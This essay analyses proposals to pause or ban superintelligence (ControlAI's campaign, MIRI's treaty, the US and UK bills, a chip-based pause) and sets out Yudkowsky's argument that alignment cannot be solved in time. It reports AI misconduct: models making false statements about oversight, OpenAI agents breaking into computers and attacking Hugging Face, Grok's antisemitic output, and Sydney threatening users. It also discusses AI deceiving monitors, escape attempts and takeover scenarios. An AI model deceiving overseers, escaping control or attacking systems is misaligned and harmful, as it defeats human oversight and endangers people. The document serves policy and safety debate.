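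Working backwards gave Leahy and colleagues a way to test other people's plans. They ask whether a plan would keep people safe from superintelligence if everyone carried it out in full. If not, they think it needs replacing, however realistic it looks. They applied the test to responsible scaling policies, under which a company commits itself to stronger safeguards as its models reach set levels of ability. They said that even if the company's tests worked and detected a dangerous system, most of what would have to happen next would still require intervention on the scale of *A Narrow Path*. Leahy and colleagues' test is useful, but it ignores the chance that a partial measure might buy time or make a stronger one possible later, and it doesn't address whether governments would agree to the full plan. One reader thought *The Compendium* did little to settle whether governments would agree,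 and hoped to learn more from *A Narrow Path*.

### Persuading legislators

In the same exchange, one of the writers advised people who wanted to influence government to offer officials technical briefings and ask for nothing in return, because many officials care about the risk but don't know what is going on. ControlAI built its campaign largely on such briefings. By August 2026, ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* listed more than 400 lawmakers briefed since November 2024 in Britain, the United States, Canada and Germany. More than 125 UK lawmakers and more than 30 Canadian ones supported the campaign, including Viscount Camrose, a former UK minister for AI, and the Conservative MP Sir John Whittingdale. ControlAI gave part of the credit to the thousands of messages the public had sent to lawmakers.

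The American campaign began in mid-2025, and Leahy now leads it as ControlAI's US director. By June 2026 ControlAI had briefed more than 100 members of Congress and congressional staff and helped people send over 195,000 messages to elected officials. The first figure includes staff, so it doesn't show how many members ControlAI had briefed.

These are the campaign's own counts, and its supporters don't necessarily want a ban. Two of the endorsements ControlAI prints don't mention a prohibition. Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, asks for an international agreement that covers the risks of superintelligent AI, and Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, says that control must come first.

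ControlAI gives more of its attention to legislators than MIRI does. MIRI also lobbies politicians, but it has put much of its effort into reaching the general public and technical critics. ControlAI's request is also easier for legislators to grant than the chip limit that Yudkowsky and Soares propose. It wants to prohibit superintelligence, which it defines as AI more powerful than any individual, company or nation, and would let other AI development continue. In 2023 Leahy had argued for a pause on AGI, which would be much less powerful than superintelligence.

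Within that narrower aim, ControlAI refuses most compromises. It opposes moratoriums on new data centres because a moratorium would leave the extinction risk in place. When the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for "pacing" in September 2026, Miotti replied in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that reaching superintelligence more slowly would do nothing about the danger. Yudkowsky, by contrast, had thought a six-month pause was better than none. Miotti's argument is strongest if nobody uses the extra time to make the systems safer, but anyone who expects a delay to help alignment research has a reason to want one.

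Miotti also said that ControlAI had shared a draft bill with congressional offices of both parties. In Britain, the group drafted the superintelligence ban that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced that month, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). In 2024 a commenter on *The Compendium* had told its writers that they lacked the political ability to make their proposals happen, since fewer than a dozen people came to protests by PauseAI, another campaign group. Less than two years later, a bill was before Parliament. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it, fewer than had backed the campaign as a whole. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government answered that a ban was not the right approach. ControlAI had already briefed the prime minister's office.

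## What the calls to stop ask for

MIRI and ControlAI both want to prevent superintelligence, but MIRI would have inspectors count chips, while ControlAI would have legislators outlaw one kind of AI. A company planning a large training run next year would have to cancel it under MIRI's scheme but might be able to go ahead under ControlAI's. Other calls to stop differ just as much, and they can be compared by what they forbid, where they draw the line, how long the prohibition lasts, what would end it and who would enforce it.

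The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, organised two of the best-known calls to stop. "Pause Giant AI Experiments", the open letter of March 2023, called for a six-month pause that was public and verifiable and included all the key actors. If that could not happen quickly, it called for governments to impose a moratorium. The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that it would be done "safely and controllably". Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), written by the drafters of an American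 bill on data centres, quotes both texts.

In November 2025 MIRI's Technical Governance Team published its sample treaty, which sets limits in FLOP. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538), which combines a temporary pause on advanced AI with a permanent ban on superintelligence. The same month in Britain, Alex Sobel introduced ControlAI's draft as the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. Neither bill is likely to pass soon, and the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes the American one as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. In early October more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed a ten-year pause that would work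 through the design of chips. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained the proposal in an interview with Nautilus.

| Demand | What it forbids | Where the line is | How long | What would end it | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training new systems | More powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | The passage of time | Laboratories, or governments if they fail to act |
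| Yudkowsky in *TIME*, March 2023 | Large training runs everywhere | A falling cap on compute, with no figure | Indefinite | No condition given | Governments, by force if necessary |
| MIRI's "off switch", May 2024 | Nothing until officials use it | Officials' judgement | As officials decide | Officials' decision | Governments |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | AI vastly more capable than people | Open-ended | Scientific consensus on safety, and strong public buy-in | Nobody named |
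| MIRI team's sample treaty, November 2025 | Training above a limit, and research towards superintelligence | 10²⁴ FLOP in total, or 10²³ in post-training | Open-ended | Development can proceed without the catastrophic risks | Member states, led by the US and China |
| US bill: the pause | Training, modifying or newly releasing advanced AI | 10²⁵ operations, adjusted yearly | Temporary, with no date | A new department has its staff and its safety rules | Department of Artificial Intelligence |
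| US bill: the ban | Developing or deploying superintelligence | Exceeds people in most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity | Permanent | Nothing | The same department, and the courts |
| UK bill, September 2026 | Developing, deploying or operating superintelligence | Could seriously damage UK security by defeating human authorities | Open-ended | No condition given | UK government, and the courts |
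| Chip proposal, October 2026 | Making chips that can train frontier models | What the chip can do | About ten years | The passage of time | The US and China, with other chip-making countries |

### Training, products and chips

Yudkowsky's moratorium, the sample treaty and the American pause all forbid training, so a regulator would not have to know what the resulting system could do. Under the American pause, according to The Standard (2026), companies could not train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one they had not yet released. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a narrower set of examples. Taken literally, the pause would stop a company from retraining a released model to fix a dangerous fault. Sanders and Casar presumably don't intend this, since they also want the new department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. Most users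 would notice little at first. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) reports that the bill would not automatically prohibit existing chatbots, although the department could order a company to modify a dangerous system, disable it or disconnect it from the internet.

A ban on superintelligence leaves most of the work leading up to it legal, which makes the ban easier to support and helps explain why Hinton and Bannon signed the same statement. However, someone has to recognise the last step towards superintelligence before a company takes it. Both bills therefore also restrict "precursors", though they define the word differently. In Sanders and Casar's bill, precursors are traits of a system. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive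 humans or to modify its own functions. In the UK bill, as Mondaq describes it, precursors are the resources or inputs that someone could use to build a superintelligence, and the government would monitor and restrict them.

Sanders had tried a more indirect approach in March 2026, with a bill to stop the construction of AI data centres until Congress passed a safety law. The findings in the bill's official text include Bill Gates's prediction that people "won't be needed for most things", so the drafters were thinking about jobs as well as catastrophe. A construction freeze limits the growth of computing power, but companies can still train whatever models they like in their existing data centres.

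Fithian, Holliday and their colleagues would restrict the chips used to train AI. Training a model requires chip operations that inference (running a finished model) does not. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which run models efficiently but are practically useless for training them. Holliday points out that this would prevent AI systems, as well as people, from training successor models. Manufacturers could also build the chips to run only models that had passed safety standards. The proposal would not freeze abilities completely, because developers also improve results by using more compute when they run a model, and cheap inference chips would make plenty of it available.

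### Why a capability line is hard to define

Each group that wants to ban superintelligence has had to write its own definition. Bloomberg Government describes the target of the 2025 Statement as AI "vastly more capable than humans". ControlAI's website compares AI with individuals, companies and nations, but its draft for Parliament uses a different test. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the draft covers systems that can seriously damage British security because they can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" human authorities. Hacking agents that could together disable the police and ministries might meet that test without being more intelligent than their makers.

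Sanders and Casar changed their wording within three weeks. When they announced the bill on 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary, covered AI that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains, which is very close to what Ngo and colleagues call AGI. By 23 September the press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, described AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains". The first wording would have permanently outlawed a system as good as a person at many kinds of work, whereas a company might eventually get permission to build one under the second.

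The later wording still leaves officials a lot to decide. Human performance could mean that of an average adult or of the best specialist in each field. To judge whether a system is ahead in most domains, officials also have to list the domains and decide how finely to divide them. A system might beat every mathematician and programmer and still be unable to run a small shop, and its developer would have a strong interest in a list with many domains where the system does badly. The bill's other test is whether a system could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. That requires no comparison with people, but nobody can safely run the experiment.

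The precursor traits are easier to test for, and some may already be present. A strict official could conclude that the models that made false statements about oversight in laboratory studies can deceive humans and are therefore illegal, while a lenient one could say that the experiments were too contrived to count.

A ban based on a system's abilities may also take effect only once the forbidden system exists, because developers find out most of what a system can do by testing it after training. Sanders and Casar seem to expect this, since one of their department's duties is to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

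### Why a compute line goes out of date

The main advantage of a compute threshold is that engineers can estimate the FLOP in a training run before it starts, from the number of chips, their speed and the time available. Under the MIRI team's treaty, developers could not use more than 10²⁴ FLOP in training or 10²³ in post-training, and would have to report runs above 10²². Sanders and Casar set the threshold for their pause at 10²⁵.

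These numbers measure the computing used to train a system, and the same amount of computing produces a more capable system every year. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given result each year, then after three years a developer could match a 10²⁵ FLOP run, the legal limit, with 1.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To keep forbidding the same abilities, the regulator would have to halve the limit every year. Yudkowsky wanted his cap to fall for this reason. Under the American bill, the secretary of the new department would adjust the threshold annually, which allows for the problem but gives one official a lot of discretion. A secretary worried about competition with China might raise the threshold.

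Better and cheaper hardware creates a different problem. As chips improve, companies far behind the frontier will train harmless systems that exceed the compute limit, and a pause would apply to them too. Llama 3 405B, released in 2024, already used about four times the American limit.

A call for a halt that gives no number isn't much easier to apply. More than 60 civil society organisations and experts want a global moratorium on frontier AI, according to Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. Before a regulator could apply it, somebody would have to define the frontier by a date, a model or an amount of compute. The 2023 letter used a model, GPT-4, but gave no way to measure whether another system was more powerful.

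Training compute also excludes work done after the main training run. The sample treaty's separate limit on post-training covers part of this, but no training threshold covers a system that stays below it and then spends a very long time computing each answer.

### One training run under each proposal

Suppose a company plans a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about twelve times what Llama 3 405B took. If 100,000 chips each did 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, they would finish in 58 days of uninterrupted work. Real runs take longer because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Fithian estimates that OpenAI probably needed more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, so a run this large is realistic.

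The American pause would stop a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 50 times its limit. The sample treaty would also stop it, since the run is 500 times the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Yudkowsky gave no figure in 2023, but any cap he could have had in mind would rule the run out. He and Soares later suggested in their book a limit of about eight advanced chips without supervision. That would stop the run without anyone counting FLOP, because eight chips as fast as the H100 would need roughly 2,000 years to complete it. The same chips could reach the treaty's limit in about four years, so the two MIRI proposals, the treaty and the chip limit, are much closer to each other than they look.

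The open letter of March 2023 would have stopped a company's training run only if the company had planned it for the next six months and had agreed to pause. By that October, the company could have started the run without going against the letter, unless governments had intervened.

Under the Statement on Superintelligence and the permanent ban in the American bill, whether the run could go ahead would depend on what the company could expect the system to do, not on the run's size. The same is true of the UK bill's definition, although ministers might decide that a cluster this big was a precursor. An off switch would not stop the run until an official used it, and a ban on new data centres would not affect a company that already had the space.

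The chip proposal would stop the run if the company still had to buy its chips. If it already owned them, the outcome would depend on the interim arrangements, under which governments would register existing training chips and check that nobody was using them for training. Fithian says the tools for this are still under development.

The proposals differ more on a smaller run. A company using 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would be at half the American limit and could go ahead, but it would be using five times what the sample treaty allows. If the company had found methods a hundred times as efficient, this run would produce as good a system as the larger one.

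### How long, and until what

In October 2023 the essayist Scott Alexander sorted proposals for a pause into several kinds. A simple pause lasts for a fixed time. A surgical pause begins when AI is advanced enough for alignment research on it to be most valuable, and lasts about as long as careful developers' lead over their competitors allows. A regulatory pause lasts until there are rules for showing that new systems are safe, and a total stop lasts indefinitely.

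The 2023 letter called for a simple pause, Sanders and Casar want a regulatory one, and Yudkowsky wanted a total stop. None of the documents in the table proposes a surgical pause, and the closest proposals are the checkpoints that some laboratories have suggested for themselves. The superintelligence bans do not fit this scheme well, because they restrict what companies may build but allow the rest of AI development to continue.

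With a fixed period, nobody has to judge whether the world is ready, but the pause ends even if nobody has learned anything. The chip proposal's ten years is twenty times the letter's six-month minimum, but only a third of the time Yudkowsky guessed the safety problem would need. Holliday called the pause "temporary but durable". It would be durable partly because the industry would need time to change back after a decade of making chips that can't train AI.

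The American pause would end once the Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). It could therefore end even if alignment research had made no progress, and a hostile Congress could prolong it for years by refusing to fund the staff. This condition seems a poor fit for people who want a pause because the technical problem is unsolved, but a reasonable one for those who think the main problem is a lack of oversight. After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call adds that they would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment.

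The two conditions in the Statement on Superintelligence are much more demanding. Scientists disagree widely about AI risk, so a "broad" consensus could take a very long time to form even if alignment research went well. The statement does not specify who would decide when that consensus existed. Public buy-in is a separate condition, and successful alignment research would not satisfy it. People might accept that a superintelligence was safe and still reject it because they did not want to lose their jobs to it.

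Sanders and Casar's bill would ban superintelligence without setting any condition for lifting the ban. This goes further than MIRI, which has not asked for a permanent ban. A later Congress could repeal the ban, and some supporters seem to have a shorter one in mind. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who endorsed the bill in a personal capacity, told its sponsors that a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future".

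### Who would make companies stop

The 2023 signatories relied first on the laboratories, and the American bill is partly a reaction to that kind of trust. Its sponsors complain in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all promised to stop or pause if their safeguards fell behind, and that none has taken meaningful steps to do so.

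Individuals who recklessly breached certain provisions of the bill could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The Standard also mentions a ten-year ban from the AI industry. Companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. They could also lose intellectual property and other assets. The charters would reverse current policy, since a Trump administration executive order rules out mandatory licensing before the release of new models.

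Sobel's bill would give British ministers criminal offences to enforce, with large fines or imprisonment. With ControlAI's support, he also proposed an amendment to a cyber security bill that would give a minister a power similar to MIRI's off switch, to shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency, as Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports. Operators would have to install the necessary equipment and hold regular drills. The minister would give them as much notice as possible, and they could challenge the decision in the High Court. This protects data centre owners, but an out-of-control agent might use the notice to copy itself elsewhere. The government has rejected the idea, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

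National laws do not reach foreign developers. Sobel's bill would require the British government to seek a worldwide ban, and Sanders and Casar would have their department and the State Department negotiate one, with export controls as another tool. The American pause would begin at once. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, object to a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement.

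The treaty drafters and the chip researchers start from an international agreement. Fithian and Holliday studied only a case in which the United States and China both want to pause, provided that each can confirm the other is doing so. Chip manufacturing gives a few other governments influence too, because a single Dutch company makes all the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and a German one makes their mirrors. Fithian thinks that these governments could greatly slow a superpower that refused to take part, but that imposing a pause on one would be much harder than reaching an agreement with it. Holliday says the United States could pause alone for some time, which might interest China in doing the same.

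## The case for halting: alignment research cannot finish in time

Proposals for a halt differ on where development should stop, but MIRI and the groups closest to it want one for the same main reason. They expect somebody to build a system that people cannot correct before researchers learn how to make such a system safe. Yudkowsky argued this in *AGI Ruin* (June 2022), nine months before he called for a worldwide moratorium. He described its 43 numbered points as a "poorly organized list of individual rants". He and Soares organized much of this material better in their 2025 book, and they answer readers' objections on the book's website.

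Yudkowsky would have accepted a powerful AI with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, but he thought researchers were not on course to manage even that. He thought people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. But he doubted they could work out what is in that textbook soon enough, and without making the mistakes that scientists usually learn from.

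### Nobody can read a trained system's goals

Training acts directly only on what a system does. Yudkowsky argues that a system can produce the right outputs for many different internal reasons, and that nobody has a general method for instilling a particular reason or checking that it is there. His main example is human evolution. Natural selection applied a simple criterion for a very long time, favouring whatever left more descendants. Yet it produced people who want many other things and who invented contraception once they were clever enough.

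When a reward depends on human judgement, a high score may mean that the system did what the judge wanted or that it fooled the judge, as the simulated claw did. Better sensors don't remove this problem, because something dangerous can happen out of view of even the best webcam while the picture looks right.

*More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes how Elon Musk's company xAI instructed its chatbot, Grok, not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. Grok then called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. Musk tried changing the instructions and complained that the problem was in the underlying model.

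Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* disputes the premise. On this view, language models only predict text, and the parts of an AI agent that set goals, plan and act are ordinary software, so engineers could read the goals in the code they wrote. This description of current agents seems too reassuring. Developers use reinforcement learning to train the model itself to choose actions that succeed, and the software around it mostly gives it the task and the tools. Presumably nobody at OpenAI programmed that software to attack Hugging Face. Pachocki shares Yudkowsky's premise, though he has no obvious interest in helping MIRI's case.

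The comparison with evolution is weaker. It is a single case, as Yudkowsky admits, though he says it is the only one in which a process of this kind has produced a general intelligence. Developers can also inspect intermediate results and retrain, which natural selection could not do. So the human case shows that goals can drift away from what training rewarded, but not how often they will. The argument for a halt can rest on the more modest claim that nobody can yet confirm what a system's goals are, which few researchers would deny.

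Yudkowsky also thought that reading a system's thoughts would help less than people hope. Training a system against a detector of bad thoughts partly improves its thoughts and partly produces bad thoughts that the detector misses. Developers could learn that a medium-strength system is planning to kill people and still not know how to build a stronger one that has no such plan.

### Only one try at the dangerous level

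Engineers usually learn from failure. Early submarines often crashed, flooded or exploded, and Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* that submarine engineering matured partly through these failures. In *AGI Ruin*, the "first critical try" is the first time anyone runs a system capable enough to kill everybody if it were unaligned. People can learn from failures before that point, but a failure on that try would leave nobody to learn from it. Yudkowsky thinks most of the danger comes from having no second try, and says that with unlimited retries people would work out within a hundred years which ideas succeed.

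His usual example of a dangerous system is one that emails DNA sequences to firms that make proteins to order, then persuades somebody to mix the products, which produces microscopic machines that copy themselves. The argument needs only some ability that lets a system permanently prevent its makers from switching it off or retraining it, so readers who find this example far-fetched can ignore it. Another of his examples is a system that breaks into other people's computers and uses them to build something smarter than itself. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into other people's computers but did not use them to build a smarter system. People survived and could study what had happened, so this was a failure they could learn from.

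There is, almost by definition, no second try after a system has taken control for good. The dispute is over whether a system could take control, and whether lesser failures would come first and teach people enough. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists both as questions they have not settled, along with how hard alignment is.

### Why tests on weaker systems may mislead

In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, Yudkowsky and Soares ask the reader to imagine choosing a colleague, Bob, as dictator of a country. As a test, he first serves as mock dictator of a town. Bob behaves well, but the townspeople are watching and can still beat him up or deny him the job, so the test gives little evidence of how he would behave with an army. An AI that cannot overpower anyone is in the same position as Bob in the town, and developers can safely experiment only on such AIs.

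An obvious improvement is to trick the AI into believing it could take over, then train it not to try. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the trick works only on a system dumb enough to fall for it. A system that has built a real escape route, and understands it in detail, is in a different situation and probably has a different kind of mind. Expecting the training to carry over to that system requires a theory of how minds change as they grow more capable, and nobody has tested such a theory.

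*AGI Ruin* gives more specific reasons for the same worry. More capable systems have options that weaker ones lack, so some problems won't appear in weaker systems. A sharp gain in ability may also break several safeguards at about the same time. Yudkowsky also expects abilities to carry over to new situations better than good goals do. Training corrects false beliefs because they lead to failed predictions, but a system with a slightly wrong goal can do well on every test case, so nothing corrects the goal until the cases change.

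One of Yudkowsky's arguments can be roughly checked. He guessed, without claiming to know, that deliberately deceiving the developers is an average alignment problem in how early it appears. If so, about half of superintelligence's alignment problems will first appear after deception does. In laboratory studies, models have already made false statements about oversight. If those count as early deception, researchers may now be able to study about half the problems on systems that can't kill anyone, but they can't say what the other half are.

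Yudkowsky and Soares use the history of physics to show that evidence can look strong and still mislead. Newton's mechanics fits an enormous number of observations, yet relying on it would ruin a mission to send a spacecraft near the speed of light. Before Einstein, the warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight error in the predicted orbit of Mercury. A regulator would have needed great nerve to refuse permission for the mission because of that error. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a real regulator would refuse, which is part of why they have little hope for an international coalition and want humanity to back off entirely.

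Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers can sometimes succeed with a technology they can't test in its final conditions, though the argument, taken literally, would rule this out. They cite space probes, where engineers with robust tools and strong predictive theories sometimes succeeded on the first attempt. So the value of testing a method on a weak system depends on how well people understand why it worked, and research could improve that understanding. The tests have some value even now, since a method that fails on a weak system is unlikely to work on a strong one.

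### Telling a real solution from a false one

Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that the field of AI safety was not making real progress, would not recognise real progress if it happened, and would "produce mostly noise" if given a billion dollars. He thought it attracted people who chose problems on which they could appear to succeed and publish a paper. Christiano is much less pessimistic about research but has a similar worry. In a passage quoted in *AI Risk Intro 2*, he says that companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing will force anyone to solve it until it is too late.

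Yudkowsky and Soares compare alignment today to chemistry when it was still alchemy. Many alchemists in 1100 had plans for turning lead into gold, but having many plans did not make it likely that one would work. Expert agreement is not much of a guide either. They note in *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?* that astronomers had agreed by about 500 CE that the Sun goes round the Earth, and largely kept to that view until Galileo saw moons circling Jupiter some eleven centuries later.

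They also use the *Titan* submersible, built by the tourism company OceanGate, as an example of measuring something without understanding it. OceanGate fitted sensors to the hull and used them to answer critics who said the carbon fibre would fail. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang, and the sensors recorded a permanent change in strain. Nobody at the company knew this was an emergency. After several more dives, the hull imploded in June 2023, killing everyone aboard.

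Yudkowsky and Soares give the same difficulty as their main objection to having AI do the alignment research. OpenAI planned this in 2023, and they say Anthropic now seems to treat it as a central part of its strategy. They believe that an AI able to solve the problem would also be able to deceive people about the solution. *Why would making humans smarter help?* adds that developers have no known correct answers for training a narrow AI to do alignment research, and no way to check whether its proposals are safe. If developers keep rejecting proposals until they can't find a flaw, they may end up accepting one whose flaws are too subtle for them to notice.

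There may also be too much research for people to check. Suppose a company ran 10,000 AI researchers, each producing 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. A thousand people reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week could read about one token in every 7,500. They could ask another AI for summaries, but then they would have to trust that AI. People do not need to read everything to check a result, since a short proof can come from a great deal of rough work, but nobody knows whether alignment research will produce results of that kind.

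In a reply to *AGI Ruin*, Evan Hubinger added some difficulties that Yudkowsky had left out. One is that no general procedure can decide from a program's code whether it has a given kind of behaviour, which follows from Rice's theorem in computer science. Hubinger considers checking hard but not hopeless, because a developer could still look for some feature of the system's internal workings that guarantees the behaviour.

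Experts' current disagreements partly fit the pessimistic view. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety because he saw no point in more speculative work and expected current strategies to be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the probability of extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Transformer argues that some of the biggest problems are far from solved. These people have seen largely the same published results, so they could not be so far apart if they had an agreed test for a solution. Still, part of the disagreement is about what future systems will be like, which a good test of current methods would not settle.

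### The time left and the time needed

In 2022 Yudkowsky based the time limit on how quickly dangerous abilities would spread. He guessed that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. By that guess, a careful leader who stopped just short of that point would gain about two years.

Estimates of when the brink will come vary widely. The median answer in MIRI's 2023 poll points to AGI in 2032. OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is 2028, but a target is not a forecast, and such a system might fall short of AGI. Growth in training inputs is a little easier to see. Fithian estimates that GPT-6 Astra needed more than six times as many chips as Meta used for Llama 3 405B two years earlier. That comparison covers two companies, relies on an outsider's estimate for one of them, and measures inputs rather than ability.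 On ability, the attack on Hugging Face came within months of Bengio and colleagues' judgement that a real loss of control was still out of reach. One incident cannot establish a growth rate, but it suggests that cautious assessments now go out of date quickly.

Advocates of a halt estimate that alignment research needs much more time. In 2022 Yudkowsky estimated a hundred years with unlimited retries. In *TIME* he suggested thirty years or more. In *I no longer believe that this civilization as it stands would get…* (2023), he wrote that even 30 to 50 years of hard work would not be enough without first making people more intelligent. In *Isn't it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?*, he and Soares say that existing models already contain enough unexplained behaviour to occupy researchers for decades. For instance, nobody fully understands why Microsoft's Bing chatbot,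 known as Sydney, threatened its users. On this view, companies that once said they had to build powerful AI to study it can stop building it now.

If alignment needs thirty years from 2023, research would finish too late whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2040. Of the answers MIRI published, only one, 52 years, would leave enough time. The conclusion therefore holds even if the capability forecasts are badly wrong. It would fail if the thirty-year estimate were far too high, and that estimate rests on Yudkowsky's judgement and on comparisons with other sciences. If Dalrymple is right, the remaining work may be small. If alignment needed only five years, research would finish in time for AGI in 2032 but might not for AGI in 2028.

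Calendar years may also be the wrong measure of how much research can be done. If AI agents could do thirty years of research in two, there might be enough time. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that the agents can supply the quantity, but people would still have to tell the good research from the bad. So the argument about time depends heavily on whether people could recognise a solution.

### If progress is gradual

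Many people who take AI risk seriously think *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes the critical moment too abrupt. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* criticizes the book for describing accidents in nuclear reactors and spacecraft but never the reactors that worked or the crews that came home. The book compares AI to a ladder that people climb in the dark, where each rung brings a reward and the top one explodes. According to the non-review, experience with AI so far does not look like this.

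*takes on takeoff* explains why it matters whether AI progress is sudden or gradual. After a sudden jump, methods that worked before may stop working, and there may be less time between a warning and a disaster. Some alignment proposals have each system help people supervise a slightly smarter successor, which depends on there being no big jump. Gradual progress would also mean a series of small gaps between testing and use instead of one large gap.

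A commenter on MIRI's *The Problem* estimated that three years of working with near-human AI, before it was obviously superintelligent, would make a takeover about a third as likely. Another reader asked whether effort was better spent on improving the odds within such a window or on steering towards a pause, and thought nobody could be very confident about either. A threefold reduction from MIRI's figure of 90% would leave 30%, though someone who expects a three-year window probably starts from a lower figure.

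Will MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the effective altruism movement, makes the broader objection in comments on *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He says that how a period of very rapid AI progress happens and is governed matters much more than when. He would rather try many measures at once, and thinks Yudkowsky and Soares come closer than he does to relying on a single one.

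Yudkowsky and Soares's reply does not depend on progress being sudden. They argue in *Will there be warning shots?* that a system a tenth of the way to superintelligence will not destroy a tenth of the planet, just as primates a tenth of the way to being human did not get a tenth of the way to the Moon. They expect escape attempts to get slightly better each time, so that none seems like news until one works. A reader defending them under the non-review conceded that an AI with a 10% chance of success might try to take over anyway, which would warn people, but thought that an AI with a 95% chance would still face a significantly new situation.

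The events of 2026 have not gone quite as they predicted. People noticed the attack on Hugging Face, and within about two months the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were calling for pacing, though that is less than MIRI wants. The rest of the reply shows that there must be a last step into conditions nobody has tested, but not that this step must be large. If each generation differs only slightly from the one before, a method is more likely to carry over, provided that developers stay long enough at each stage to find out what has changed. Competition makes it harder to stay that long, which is why some people who expect gradual progress also want a slowdown.

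### What a halt needs from the argument

The case for a halt is not much weaker without the claims about microscopic machines, a sharp threshold, or alignment being bound to fail. Clara Collier, who criticised the book in Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, wrote in a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED* that she would have agreed with a book claiming an "unacceptably high chance" that everyone might die. *Book Review* accepts the main claim with "probably" added. MacAskill says he knows of nobody who puts the chance of ruin at 10% and thinks only a global moratorium can reduce it, though he grants that the position is logically possible.

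This argument for a halt holds only if AI could fail in a way people can't reverse, the success of alignment methods today is too little evidence that they will work on systems capable of such a failure, and there is too little time to solve that problem while development continues. If any of these is false, alignment research alongside development might be enough. Someone could still want a halt for another reason, such as preventing deliberate misuse or protecting jobs.

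A mild form of the claim that nobody can recognise a solution helps advocates of a halt, because it explains why more money and AI labour might not speed up alignment research. The strong form Yudkowsky gave in 2023 is awkward for them, because it also means that thirty extra years of ordinary research would achieve nothing. A halt would then help only if it lasted until the enhanced researchers he and Soares hope for could take over.

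The case for halting also depends on whether governments can stop the work, and Yudkowsky changed his mind about that. In *AGI Ruin* he wrote that if the leading developers all refrained from building dangerous AI, they would only delay the deadline, unless progress in both chips and software stopped completely worldwide, which he did not expect. He thought somebody would need an aligned AI powerful enough to prevent everyone else from building a dangerous one. He gave "burn all GPUs" as an example of the power required, while saying that he did not advocate it. By March 2023, nine months later, he was asking governments to shut down the large GPU clusters, though his view of alignment research had barely changed.

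He and Soares also don't think governments could keep up a ban forever. They write in *Can a monitoring regime last forever?* that researchers would eventually find more efficient methods, or that somebody would get round the ban. They hope it would last several decades, by which time they expect genetic engineering to have produced significantly smarter people.

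## The case for continuing technical research alongside development

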